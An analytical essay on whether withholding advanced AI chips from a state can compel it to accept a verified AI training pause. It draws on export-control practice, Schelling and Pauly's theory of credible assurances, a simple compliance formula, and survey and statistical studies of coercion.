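# Credible sanctions relief as a condition for coercive chip denial to succeed

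## Chip denial, AI pauses and three reasons to withhold chips

Chip denial means withholding advanced AI chips from a state, along with the equipment for making them and remote access to computers that contain them. The United States has practised it against China on a large scale since 2022, mainly to slow the growth of Chinese computing power. Some people who fear the consequences of very capable AI think a coalition of the states that control the chip supply could also withhold chips from another state, the target, until it agrees to a pause. A pause here means a verified halt to, or cap on, the training of more capable frontier AI systems. Frontier systems are the most capable systems of their time.

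The idea relies on the facts that frontier AI needs a great many specialized chips and that very few firms can make them.

### Why frontier AI depends on a few suppliers

Training an AI model means running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting billions of numerical settings. Ordinary processors are far too slow for this, so developers use AI chips, which do huge numbers of calculations at once. Each "chip" is actually a package in which a logic die, the piece of silicon that calculates, sits next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of these packages working together.

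Because chips differ in speed, analysts often measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia processor that began shipping in 2022. By Epoch AI's count, the largest AI data centre had about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May 2026, and the capacity of the largest centre had been doubling every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. A state that can no longer get new chips therefore falls behind even if it keeps all the chips it has.

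Chips are also better suited to government control than algorithms or finished models, which anyone who has the files can copy. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons that recur in the literature. First, large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Second, suppliers can refuse to sell the hardware. Third, the operations in a training run can be counted, which gives a rough measure of how capable the resulting model may be.

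Chip production depends on companies in a handful of countries. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, by Bradford, Li and Waxman, describes how American companies such as Nvidia design the chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the circuit patterns onto silicon. One laser in such a machine has more than 450,000 parts. Japanese and South Korean firms supply other equipment, and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory. The paper cites a 2022 estimate that TSMC made 92% of the most advanced chips that US companies designed. A country holds a chokepoint if it can perform a step that no other country can. China has some chokepoints near the start of the chain, in raw materials such as rare earths.

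Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, shows how far a large and determined country gets without that chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total computing power comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even that share overstates what Chinese industry can produce on its own, because some of the chips use foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the computing power Huawei produces could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. These are modelled estimates, but the gap is so wide that Huawei would still be far behind even if they were well off.

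### How an export control works

An export control is a requirement to ask permission to export. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, gives or refuses that permission. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), written for members of the US Congress, describes the main instruments.

The Commerce Control List is a list of goods. BIS sets technical thresholds, and a company must apply for a licence to ship a chip above them to a restricted country. Officials may review applications under a "presumption of denial", which means they normally refuse but can still approve a particular sale. Companies can design chips to fall below the thresholds. After the 2022 controls covered two of its chips, Nvidia released versions for China with slower links between processors, and BIS then had to extend the rules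 to those.

The Entity List restricts sales to specific foreign organisations that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to supply them. The list covers only the organisations it names. After Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government in 2020, BIS did not list Honor, which resumed dealing with American suppliers.

Neither list would achieve much if a Taiwanese factory could fill the order, so the United States also claims authority over certain foreign-made goods under its foreign direct product rule. If a factory abroad uses American technology, software or equipment to make a controlled item, the item needs an American licence even if it never passes through the United States. BIS applied the rule to chips for Huawei in 2020 and has widened it since. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export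 Controls* explains that the December 2024 version offered an inducement to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands, which could obtain exemptions by adopting matching controls.

A coalition would have to build on that kind of alignment, and a supplier group has begun to form. In December 2025 the US State Department announced Pax Silica, an AI supply-chain initiative with eleven signatory states. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* notes that Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to the two most important companies, participate but have not signed. The initiative's declared aim is a shared economic order among its members, which is unrelated to pausing AI.

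Licensing also covers only the sale of a chip, and Ansari points out that the controls themselves give officials no way to check who uses it afterwards, whether it has moved on through a third country, or whether a restricted customer is renting equivalent computing power over the internet. He adds that the approach works only while manufacturing stays concentrated, a period he thinks is getting shorter.

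### What a pause would forbid

Proposals differ in what they would prohibit. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted, and people could go on using existing models.

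By Epoch AI's figures, the largest known training run by mid-2026 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, five hundred times the proposed cap. A looser pause might freeze training at the current frontier. Either version would need inspections, because a data centre training a new model looks much like one serving customers from the outside. Scher and colleagues would put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about half a million dollars' worth of hardware in 2025, into monitored facilities. They would also restrict some research, arguing that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. Without such restrictions, a fixed cap on operations would permit more capable models every year.

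Supporters of an AI pause give two reasons for coercing states that never signed up to it. The first is that a superhuman system that could escape human control would endanger everyone, wherever it was built. The second is that less cautious developers would catch up while the cautious ones paused. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if America and China both paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These figures are rough and AI has moved quickly since, but the argument does not depend on them. Both reasons do depend on the supporters' view of the risk, so a reader who doubts the danger will not accept the first and may see little point in the second.

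In their draft, the United States and China lead the coalition together, and the hold-outs are other countries. But nearly all practical experience with chip denial comes from American controls on China. A future pause coalition could target China, or a smaller state facing both powers.

### One ban, three purposes

Governments withhold chips for different reasons, and the wording of a licensing rule does not reveal which one is at work.

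The coalition might withhold chips for three reasons. The simplest is to prevent the target from building frontier AI, or at least to delay it. American policy has mostly had this purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service, its stated aims are to keep the US lead in advanced chips and to slow China's development of competitive capabilities. The coalition might also want to compel the target to accept a pause, and withhold chips until it does. Or it might want something to give up in exchange for a concession, which need not concern AI. In July 2025 BIS dropped a licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms.

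Suppose a coalition requires a licence to send any chip as fast as an H100 to a certain country, and refuses every application. Two years later the country's government offers to cap its training runs and let inspectors in.

If the purpose was incapacity, the offer changes little, because officials still want to keep the chips away. It may even persuade them that the ban is working and should stay. If the purpose was to compel a pause, the offer is what the ban was meant to produce, and the coalition now has to decide what it will restore and when. If the purpose was a trade, the coalition's negotiators will ask what else they could get. They might reopen sales in return for magnets while the training runs continue.

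A chip ban meant to incapacitate the target limits what it can do, so the ban needs neither the target's agreement nor stated terms for ending it. The target can protest, smuggle chips or build its own factories, and the ban still succeeds to the extent that the target ends up with fewer chips. Compulsion and trade do need terms for lifting the ban, because they depend on a decision by the target's government. It must choose to stop its training runs, admit inspectors or accept the trade, and it will compare its prospects if it does so with its prospects if it refuses. A ban that continues in either case gives it no reason to comply.

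Even a tight chip ban could not enforce a pause with a cap as low as 10^24 operations without the target's consent, because the target can exceed the cap with chips it already has. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1, a model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and Bradford and colleagues report the company's claim to have matched ChatGPT with roughly 2,000 of Nvidia's lower-performance chips. China has far larger stocks than that. A single site described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* holds Huawei chips equivalent to an estimated 81,000 H100s. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that a Microsoft site about four and a half times as powerful could train 23 models of GPT-4's size every month. Proportionally, the Huawei site could train five a month, though the real number would be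 lower because Huawei's software is much less mature and DeepSeek has already failed once to complete a training run on its chips. Denial can keep such a country well behind the frontier, but getting inspectors into the Hohhot site would require either Beijing's consent or force.

In practice, the purposes overlap. Scher and colleagues expect their coalition either to "integrate" other potential developers into the agreement, which is compulsion, or to "sufficiently suppress" them, which is incapacity. The United States has combined incapacity with trade, and some former officials have objected, noting that Washington used to refuse to negotiate over security controls at all. To judge whether compliance would restore its access to chips, a target has to work out which purpose the coalition is pursuing, and the coalition's members may not agree on the answer.

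### Compellence, deterrence, relief and exit terms

Compellence uses threats or continuing pain to make a target do something or stop doing something, while deterrence uses threats to keep it from starting. A warning that any state starting a forbidden training run will lose its chip supply is deterrence. If it works, the run never starts and the chips keep arriving. Withholding chips from a state until it stops a run already under way is compellence. The economist Thomas Schelling, who coined the word, argued that such pressure must come with a promise to end it if the target complies. A pause would need compellence to make a reluctant state join and deterrence to keep it from leaving.

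Relief means lifting, suspending or easing sanctions or chip denial in return for compliance. A government can repeal a rule, suspend it for a year, take one company off a list, or leave every rule in place and license a single shipment. Exit terms state what the target must do for denial to end, which side moves first, and what guarantees would hold the coalition to its word afterwards.

Can chip denial get a state to accept a pause if the state does not believe the denial will end once it complies? If not, which exit terms would give the state a reason to negotiate instead of escalating?

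## Why a threat needs a believable promise to stop

Schelling's view implies that chip denial cannot force a state to pause if it expects the denial to continue whether or not it pauses. Political scientists have since asked why promises of relief are so hard to believe, even when the coercer means to keep them. Some have argued that many disputes need no such promise.

### A threat has to leave a choice

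In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguished coercion from brute force. The same distinction separates a chip ban meant to compel from one meant to incapacitate. Coercion works only if the victim believes that his own behaviour determines whether he gets hurt. The prospect of certain death "may stun him, but it gives him no choice".

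Schelling used prison to show that the same instrument can either physically restrain people or deter them by threat. A government that locks up criminals to keep them off the streets succeeds by holding many of them, while one that uses prison as a threat succeeds by holding few. By the same reasoning, a chip ban meant to compel a pause succeeds when the target pauses and the coalition can lift the ban.

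He also thought coercion needs some overlap of interests. If the coercer wanted the target's pain above all else, the two would just go on hurting each other. A bargain is possible when the coercer cares little about the pain and much more about what it can get the target to do.

In the next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explained why the promise is easier to demonstrate in deterrence. A guard who says "one more step and I shoot" implies that he won't shoot if the intruder stops. Each minute that the intruder stays put and the guard holds his fire confirms the promise. In compellence, the victim must act on a promise he has not yet seen the coercer keep. If a gunman orders him back a mile, he may wonder whether he will then be ordered back another. Schelling thought it hard for a coercer to settle this doubt in advance without a long record of keeping his word.

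Compellent demands are also vaguer than deterrent ones. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" doesn't specify how far. And a coercive campaign changes the situation, which tempts the coercer to revise its aims partway through.

A coalition that kept shipping chips to a state while warning it against a forbidden training run would show its good faith with each delivery. After years of denying chips, the coalition would have no such record to support a promise to resume shipments. It would also have to specify how much of a pause would be enough to end the denial, and proposals range from a freeze at the current frontier to a cap hundreds of times lower.

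Schelling added two practical conditions. The coercer must be able to stop or reverse its action when the victim complies. If compliance takes time, the bargain also needs a pledge, a hostage or a punishment that the coercer can resume. A pause in training requires compliance over time, because a government that stops today can start again next year.

One of Schelling's examples shows a supply cut-off working. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and said they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. The army depended completely on those supplies, and it withdrew. Schelling thought the pressure worked because it was quiet and gave the French no attack to respond to. It must also have helped that Truman asked for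 only one thing and had little reason to keep withholding supplies from an ally once he got it.

### The choice after the concession

In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) builds a theory on Schelling's remarks. He starts from the field's dominant decision tree, in which a coercer decides whether to make a threat and the target decides whether to concede or defy. If the target defies, the coercer either carries out the threat or backs down. If the target concedes, the tree ends in peace. Pauly adds another choice after the target concedes, because the coercer may still punish it even though it has done what the coercer asked.

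For chip denial, his tree has four possible endings:

| | Coalition withholds chips | Coalition supplies chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Target refuses to pause** | It carries out the threat | It backs down |
| **Target pauses** | It punishes compliance | It keeps its promise |

A sensible target considers the bottom row before deciding. Pauly calls the promise at stake there "coercive assurance", meaning a stated or implied commitment to withhold or end the punishment if the target complies.

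Pauly objects to calling the promise to stop a "carrot". A carrot is an extra benefit, such as subsidised computing power for a state that pauses, whereas letting that state buy chips on ordinary terms again only ends a punishment. In the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, he illustrates the difference with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Washington threatened to invade Cuba but pledged not to if the Soviet missiles left. It also secretly offered a carrot, the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Pauly sides with a minority of scholars who think the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would have settled for the pledge alone.

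The same chapter gives the cruder example of WannaCry, a virus that hackers linked to North Korea used in 2017 to lock the files on 230,000 computers. The hackers demanded $300 to $600 from each victim but gave little sign that they would unlock anything in return, and after a week only about 300 victims had paid. Many victims presumably had backups or could live without the files, so the comparison is loose. But the files were already locked, so few victims can have refused because they thought the hackers were bluffing.

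States struggle to make the promise to stop believable because the steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the promise less so. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. A coercer strong enough to punish a target for defiance could also punish it after it complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro make the same argument about power in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* and test it in a survey experiment.

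The trade-off is probably looser than the name suggests. Pauly (2019), in *Stop or I'll Shoot, Comply and I Won't*, the doctoral thesis that preceded the book, argued that the credibility of a threat and the credibility of a promise to stop do not always move together. For chip denial, the trade-off could depend on how the ban is strengthened. Catching more smugglers makes a ban more effective without affecting anyone's power to end it. Writing the ban into a statute that only a legislature can repeal makes the threat more credible but also makes it harder to credibly promise relief.

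### Why targets expect punishment anyway

Some coercers negotiate only as cover for an attack. Others are sincere but may still punish a target that complies. Pauly finds three reasons for a target to fear this and proposes a remedy for each. He tests his argument on nuclear bargaining with South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran.

If a coercer attaches a single punishment to two demands, a target that meets one is still punished for the other. Suppose the coalition denies a state chips over both its arms sales and its training runs. The state could pause its training runs and still be denied chips because of its arms sales. Pauly proposes tying each demand to its own punishment, so that meeting one brings some relief. Separating the demands takes political effort, since interest groups resist having their own demand split off from the rest. That effort helps make the promise of relief believable,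 because a coercer that planned to punish the target regardless would have little reason to go to the trouble.

Targets may also face several coercers who disagree about how much the target must concede. Pauly calls a coalition member that wants more than the lead negotiator a potential spoiler, because it may go on punishing the target after the others have settled. In 1757 a French general accepted the surrender of a British garrison at Fort William Henry, in colonial New York, and promised to let it leave. The French could not keep that promise. Their Native American allies had travelled hundreds of miles for plunder and felt cheated of it, and some attacked the retreating column.

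The chip supply chain has several chokepoints, and a state that controls one can keep part of a ban in place by itself. If full relief required five governments to lift their controls, and the target gave each an independent 90% chance of doing so, it would see only a 59% chance of full relief. Opponents of relief within a government can also obstruct it, as in 2017, when the US Congress restricted the president's ability to lift certain sanctions on Russia. Pauly advises coercers to win over such spoilers, compensate them or exclude them from the talks, and to let the target see them doing it.

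A concession can also reveal what the target has hidden. Inspectors who come to verify a pause might find an undeclared data centre or smuggled chips, and the coalition might respond with new demands even if it had honestly meant to lift the ban. It cannot know in advance how it will react to facts it does not have, so the target may prefer to admit nothing. Pauly's remedy is to show the target how much the coalition already knows, as a detective might with a suspect, so that confessing does the target little further harm. A coalition could share its list of suspected sites before asking for a declaration. Its intelligence agencies might object, though, and the list would not reassure the target about sites they had missed.

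The third remedy Pauly suggested in the thesis was to let the target deny that it had conceded. Schelling had noticed that a target giving in to a compellent threat has to do something everyone can see. A government might present a pause as its own safety policy, but foreign inspectors would make that harder to believe.

### The arithmetic of complying

Pauly describes conceding as a gamble. The target weighs what it would give up, how likely and how painful the punishment would be, and how likely it is to be punished even if it concedes.

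Let *p* be the chance that denial continues if the target refuses to pause, and *q* the chance that it continues if the target complies. Let *d* be the target's loss from denial and *v* the value it places on carrying on with its training runs. If it refuses, it keeps *v* and expects to lose *p* × *d*. If it complies, it gives up *v* and expects to lose *q* × *d*. So it does better by complying when

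(*p* − *q*) × *d* > *v*

The term in brackets is how much the target's own behaviour changes its chances. The illustrative numbers below set *p* at 0.95, so that the threat is almost certain, and *v* at 40.

| Situation | *q* | *d* | (*p* − *q*) × *d* | Target's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable promise | 0.1 | 100 | 85 | Comply |
| Doubtful promise | 0.6 | 100 | 35 | Refuse |
| Doubtful promise, double the pain | 0.6 | 200 | 70 | Comply |
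| Double the pain, and a weaker promise | 0.8 | 200 | 30 | Refuse |

In the second row, the target would lose more than twice the value of its training runs under denial, but it still refuses. Making the threat certain would not change its decision, because raising *p* to 1 brings the result only to 40, which equals the value of carrying on. Lowering *q* from 0.6 to 0.5 would make it comply. If the target already believes the threat, the coercer can gain little by making it more credible.

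Doubling the pain restores compliance in the example because the highest *q* that the target will tolerate rises from 0.55 to 0.75. This fits Pauly's observation that targets accept a greater risk of being punished despite complying when the alternative is worse. But the coalition may have tightened the ban by recruiting an ally with demands of its own, or by passing a law that officials cannot waive. If that pushes *q* to 0.8, the target refuses again, even though the ban is harsher. Once *q* is as high as *p*, no amount of pain produces compliance, because the bracket is zero.

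The formula requires relief to be likely enough, not certain. It treats denial as all or nothing, although a coalition could restore some chips and withhold others. It also assumes that denial hurts the target equally whether or not it has paused. A country that has stopped frontier training has less use for the newest chips, so continued denial would probably hurt it less, and it could tolerate a somewhat higher *q* than the table implies.

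A state that paused its training runs would also reconsider the pause every few months. Pauly cites research by Andrew Miller, which found that armed groups attack civilians much less after the International Criminal Court indicts people affiliated with them, but that attacks return to their earlier level if the indictments stay in place. A government that stopped its training runs and still received no chips could likewise lose patience and resume them.

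A target that refuses may lash out, as Pauly notes, rather than carry on as before. It has less to lose by doing so if it expects denial whether or not it complies. A state convinced that it will never get chips might cut off its own rare earth exports or do something more dangerous, and the coalition would have fewer chips left that it could threaten to withhold.

### What complying costs later

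Even prompt relief may not persuade a target to comply if complying would leave it weaker in the next dispute. Cebul and colleagues trace this commitment problem to work by James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006). When a deal would shift power substantially, the side that gains strength cannot credibly promise not to use it later. Knowing this, the other side may refuse terms that look acceptable today. When Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland region to Germany in 1938, it also lost its border fortifications and was then too weak to resist the next demand.

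The later loss is added to *v* on the right-hand side of the formula. Suppose the target would lose 50 in future bargaining by complying, which brings that side to 90. With a believable promise, the left-hand side is only 85, so the target refuses. The coalition could therefore fail even if it were entirely trustworthy about lifting the ban.

Relief can make a state more vulnerable to later threats. Hawaii signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876, and its sugar industry came to depend on American buyers. When the agreement came up for renewal, Washington used that dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. Restored chip sales could have a similar effect. If customers in the target state went back to Nvidia, domestic chipmakers would lose orders and the next ban would hurt more. The state could protect itself by telling its companies to keep buying domestic chips,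 but then it would benefit less from the restored sales.

How much strength the target would lose by pausing depends heavily on whether the coalition pauses too. The target loses less if everybody stops at the same level than if it stops alone. Even in a joint pause, it would have shown inspectors where its data centres are, and its engineers may have moved to other work.

Pauly thinks targets worry about immediate relief first and later disputes second. A target that trusts relief will come may comply even though the coercer could reimpose the punishment later, but guarantees about the distant future won't matter to a target that doubts it will get any relief at all. That seems right for a weak state in a crisis, but a large country that expects to compete in AI for decades might well give more weight to what it could lose later.

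Conceding can also damage a target's reputation, which may help to explain why stronger states often fail to compel weaker ones. Pauly reports in the book's introduction, *When Do Threats Work?*, that stronger states have achieved their compellent aims only 36% of the time. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that a target that gives in once may invite further demands, so it has reason to resist even a threat it fully believes. The challenger could compensate by offering a side payment or asking for less, but *Goliath's Curse* argues that military strength adds to the information problems challengers face, which makes it harder to get the offer right.

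Sechser adds in a later work, *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, that strength encourages coercers to ask for too much. In 1939 Stalin demanded a naval base, a stretch of border territory and several islands from Finland, and he passed up Finnish counteroffers because he expected to win a war easily. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Stalin gained more land than he had first demanded, so a coercer does not always lose when a threat fails. A coalition confident in its chokepoints might likewise insist on a cap of 10^24 operations where the target would have accepted a freeze at the frontier. The larger demand raises *v*, and a promise of relief does not reverse that increase.

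Cebul and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation than reputation. They think the target resists because it expects intolerable demands whatever it does, and would rather keep what it has in the meantime. Treisman (2004) also weakens the reputation argument, pointing out that a state with limited resources may appease one challenger to save enough to deter others. A country short of chips and money could accept a pause for the same reason.

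### Disputes that need no special promise

Kydd and McManus (2017) take a narrower view of when assurances matter. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* models a crisis in which each side can use threats to try to improve its position or assurances to try to calm the other. Both sides usually prefer a range of settlements to war, and a threat helps a state get a better settlement within that range. Assurances are necessary only when war would break out without them, either because the sides place too little value on intermediate settlements or because power is shifting.

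Schelling's view and Kydd and McManus's conflict less than they seem to. Schelling counted the unspoken "and if you stop I won't" as an assurance, so in his sense every coercive threat contains one. Kydd and McManus examine when a state has to go further and give an assurance that it would be penalized for breaking. In their model, voters or allies at home punish a leader who breaks a public promise. Cebul and colleagues note that other scholars doubt whether such punishment is severe enough to make a promise credible.

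Chip denial plausibly meets both of the conditions under which Kydd and McManus find that a coercer needs to give an assurance. Computing power for frontier training has been growing several-fold a year, so a state that stops while others continue loses ground quickly. Compromises may also look poor to those who want the pause, because anyone who believes that a single superhuman system could endanger everyone will see little value in a deal that only halves the number of dangerous training runs. Kydd and McManus's model is about war, and a trade ban is a milder fallback, so this is an argument by analogy.

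### Why the coalition might keep the ban

Scholars long assumed that a rational coercer would stop punishing its target once it had what it wanted, because punishment uses up the coercer's own resources, such as aircraft and pilots in a bombing campaign. Pauly thinks this reasoning is insufficient, because a coercer may gain by weakening an adversary that has already complied, or by making an example of it. In 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American ship, the Mayaguez, and Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even after the United States had secured the crew's release. He wanted other governments to see what happened to hostage-takers.

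The usual reply is even weaker for chip denial. A ban costs the coalition's firms sales and may provoke retaliation, but it risks no soldiers, and it brings benefits that do not depend on the target's defiance. Denying a rival chips keeps them from speeding up its industry or its armed forces, whether or not it has paused frontier training. The declared aims of American controls, to keep a lead and to slow China down, would still apply if China paused. In Schelling's terms, the coalition would get satisfaction from the target's pain, which leaves less room for a bargain.

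The costs and benefits also fall on different members. A country that lives by selling chips or chipmaking machines loses more from a ban than a great power does, and probably gains less from holding back that power's rival. It will therefore want to lift the ban sooner, which should reassure a target considering compliance. But it may also sell before the target complies, which lowers *p*.

The ban also stays in place by default. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly notes that force is often "off" during negotiations, so a coercer keeps its promise by doing nothing. Sanctions are already "on", so someone has to lift them to keep the promise. Under a presumption of denial, officials keep refusing chips unless someone changes the rules.

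A threat is most reassuring when complying with it ends it automatically. In 1890 the United States ended Hawaiian sugar's advantage in its market by admitting raw sugar from every country duty-free and paying a subsidy to American growers. The islands fell into a depression, and many planters who had opposed joining the United States changed their minds because annexation would give them the subsidy too. A coalition that cared only about dangerous training runs would come close to this ideal, since a verified pause would remove its reason for denying chips. But new chips would let the target resume training on a larger scale if it broke the deal, and they would be hard to take back once delivered. Even a coalition with no interest in rivalry would therefore have some reason to withhold them.

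The target's leverage is its ability to break the pause. Pauly argues that a bargain is easier to trust when either party can punish the other for cheating. If a government stopped its training runs and got nothing in return, it could restart them. The coalition would lose the pause it had sought, and would find its next target harder to persuade. How much this restrains the coalition depends on how dangerous a restart would be. Under a freeze at the frontier, long denial leaves the target with ageing chips that cannot reach the limit, so the coalition has less and less to fear from breaking its promise. Under a cap of 10^24 operations, those old chips would still be enough to break the pause.

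## Survey experiments and statistics on coercion

If Schelling and Pauly are right, people facing a threat should resist less when they believe that giving in will end the pressure. Cebul and colleagues tested this in March 2018 by asking a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to advise a president during an invented crisis with China. The researchers registered their predictions before running the survey, which made selective reporting harder.

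### An invented crisis with China

The crisis takes place in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, an uninhabited chain that Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. If the United States refuses, China will harass American patrols to drive them out of nearby waters. The Chinese president adds that he looks forward to peaceful relations afterwards.

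The researchers randomly varied whether respondents read that China or the United States had military superiority in the area. All respondents read that China and Vietnam had agreed in 2020 to divide the Paracel Islands. The researchers also randomly varied whether China had kept to the agreement since then or had pressed Vietnam to renegotiate. Cebul and colleagues say that a state has a "reputation for restraint" if it sticks to such deals and makes no further demands on those who comply.

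Respondents then chose among four responses to China's demand, from accepting it to rejecting it even if more than 100 Americans died. They also rated how likely China was to carry out its threat if refused, and to challenge American forces later even if it got the islands. The ratings ran from 0 to 4, with "as likely as not" in the middle. In the results, a higher score for China's promise means more trust that it would leave American forces alone.

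| Average change in | When China was militarily superior | When China had kept its deal with Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in China's promise | −0.181 | +0.340 |
| Belief in China's threat | +0.397 | −0.005 |
| Willingness to resist | −0.184 | −0.287 |

The kept deal raised average trust from 1.72 to 2.06, from just below "as likely as not" to just above it. It also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist, but had no detectable effect on their belief in the threat. A coercer may therefore be able to escape the assurance dilemma by building a record of keeping its word, which would make its promises more believable without weakening its threats.

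Chinese superiority made the threat more believable and the promise less believable, as the theory predicts. But the threat's credibility rose about twice as much as the promise's fell, and respondents were more willing to give in to a strong China than to a weak one. Strength had a drawback in this experiment, but the benefit outweighed it, so the result does not support the idea that strength generally makes coercion fail.

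The balance could be different for chip denial. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent saw only an even chance that China would carry out its threat, so greater strength could still make the threat much more believable. They expect extra power to help less, and perhaps to backfire, when the target already believes the threat. A state that has gone without chips for years hardly needs convincing that the coalition will withhold them.

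The researchers also estimated how much of each effect worked through each belief. Chinese power reduced people's trust, which made them readier to resist, but it also made the threat more believable, which made them readier to give in. This analysis assumes that nothing unmeasured influenced both people's beliefs and their advice. Somebody who dislikes China, for example, might distrust its promises and also want to stand firm. Cebul and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out such influences.

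Another weakness is that the experiment compared a kept promise only with a broken one. No group read about a China with no record, so the 13% could mean that a good record reassures people, that a bad one alarms them, or both. A coalition would want to know which, because it has no record of restoring chips after a pause. The wording was also rather strong. According to the article's *Supplemental Appendix (Online)* (2021), people in the broken-promise group read that Vietnam doubted China would "ever be satisfied with a compromise accord", which comes close to telling them what to think.

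The effects were also modest. China's record accounted for less than 2% of the variation in willingness to resist. Older people were more inclined to stand firm, and after adjusting for respondents' backgrounds, the effect of China's record was about as large as that of a sixteen-year difference in age. That still seems a fair amount for a few lines about an agreement with another country.

Ordinary citizens also don't decide whether a state stops its training runs. Leaders tend to be more patient and better at anticipating an opponent's moves, so they might think harder about what happens after they concede. Cebul and colleagues looked for signs of this among the 296 respondents over 40 with a degree. In this group, the kept deal reduced willingness to resist about 1.5 times as much as in the full sample, while Chinese superiority had no clear effect on it. Both results fit the theory, but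 the group is small and a poor proxy for ministers.

Even with a better sample, the invented crisis would still differ from a chip ban, because China could keep its promise by leaving American patrols alone, while a coalition would have to lift a ban already in force.

### How often threats work

The historical record suggests that powerful states are bad at coercion. Pauly cites works from 1978, 1994 and 2003 that put the success rate of American threats at 18%, 29% and 31%. He also gives a rate of 36% for stronger states of any nationality, and cites a review by Alexander Downes that found an average of 35% across the major studies.

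The rates differ partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a threat and what counts as success. The 31% comes from a volume edited by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin. Cebul and colleagues report that the volume covers 15 prominent American cases and contains no complete success, so the 31% presumably includes partial ones. In a 1986 collection, Petersen counted every war between states as a failed threat. The collection therefore includes the surprise attack on Israel in 1973, although Egypt and Syria had made no demand beforehand. Counting wars this way makes threats look less effective than they are.

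In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) counted more strictly, including a case only if one state explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened military force if it refused. He found 210 such threats and recorded whether the target complied fully, partly or not at all. The 36% that Pauly quotes is the rate of full compliance when the threatening state spent more on its military than the target.

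| Threats | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| By a state with higher military spending than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| By a state with lower military spending than the target | 47 | 59.6% |
| By a nuclear-armed state against one without nuclear weapons | 33 | 18.2% |
| With no nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| With a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Without a show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

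The contrast between stronger and weaker states fits the argument that strong states struggle to promise restraint, but it also fits several other explanations. Cebul and colleagues mention Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's view that a dominant power can carry out its threats without much sacrifice, so making them reveals little about its resolve. A commentary for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum on international history and security, cites the argument that opponents can hamper American operations by putting civilians in harm's way, because the United States is reluctant to kill them. Other data on nuclear weapons point the opposite way. Sechser notes that Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that states with nuclear superiority were more likely to win crises.

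States also choose when to make threats. A weak state will probably threaten a neighbour only when it expects the neighbour to give way, whereas a strong one can risk threatening stubborn opponents. In that case, strong states would have a lower success rate even if strength helped in every dispute. Sechser presents his percentages as simple comparisons and warns that they do not replace an analysis that considers several factors together.

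The success of threats backed by a show of force supports the older view that credible threats matter. It is little evidence against the need for a promise as well, because a target can believe both the threat and the promise.

Sechser's dataset cannot show how much the promise contributes, because none of its eleven variables records whether the threatening state offered to stop or kept its word. The dataset also includes threats by leaders who may have meant to attack in any case, since the target could not be sure of that at the time. In 73 of the 210 cases, the threatening state made demands on more than one kind of issue, such as territory and policy. Pauly's theory predicts that such threats would fail more often, and researchers could test this with Sechser's data.

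Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, came closer to testing the fear of further demands. He examined more than 200 coercive threats for features that would make another challenge more likely. According to Cebul and colleagues, he found that targets were more likely to resist a state that was nearby, had been aggressive towards them before, or could project military power over a distance, and that coercers less able to challenge the target again succeeded more often.

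He acknowledged that his data could not prove that doubts about the coercer's promise caused this. Still, some of these features should also make a threat more believable. A neighbour with a powerful army can plainly carry out an attack, so targets who thought only about the threat should give in more readily. They resisted more, which suggests that the prospect of further demands strongly influenced them, though the selection problem affects this study too.

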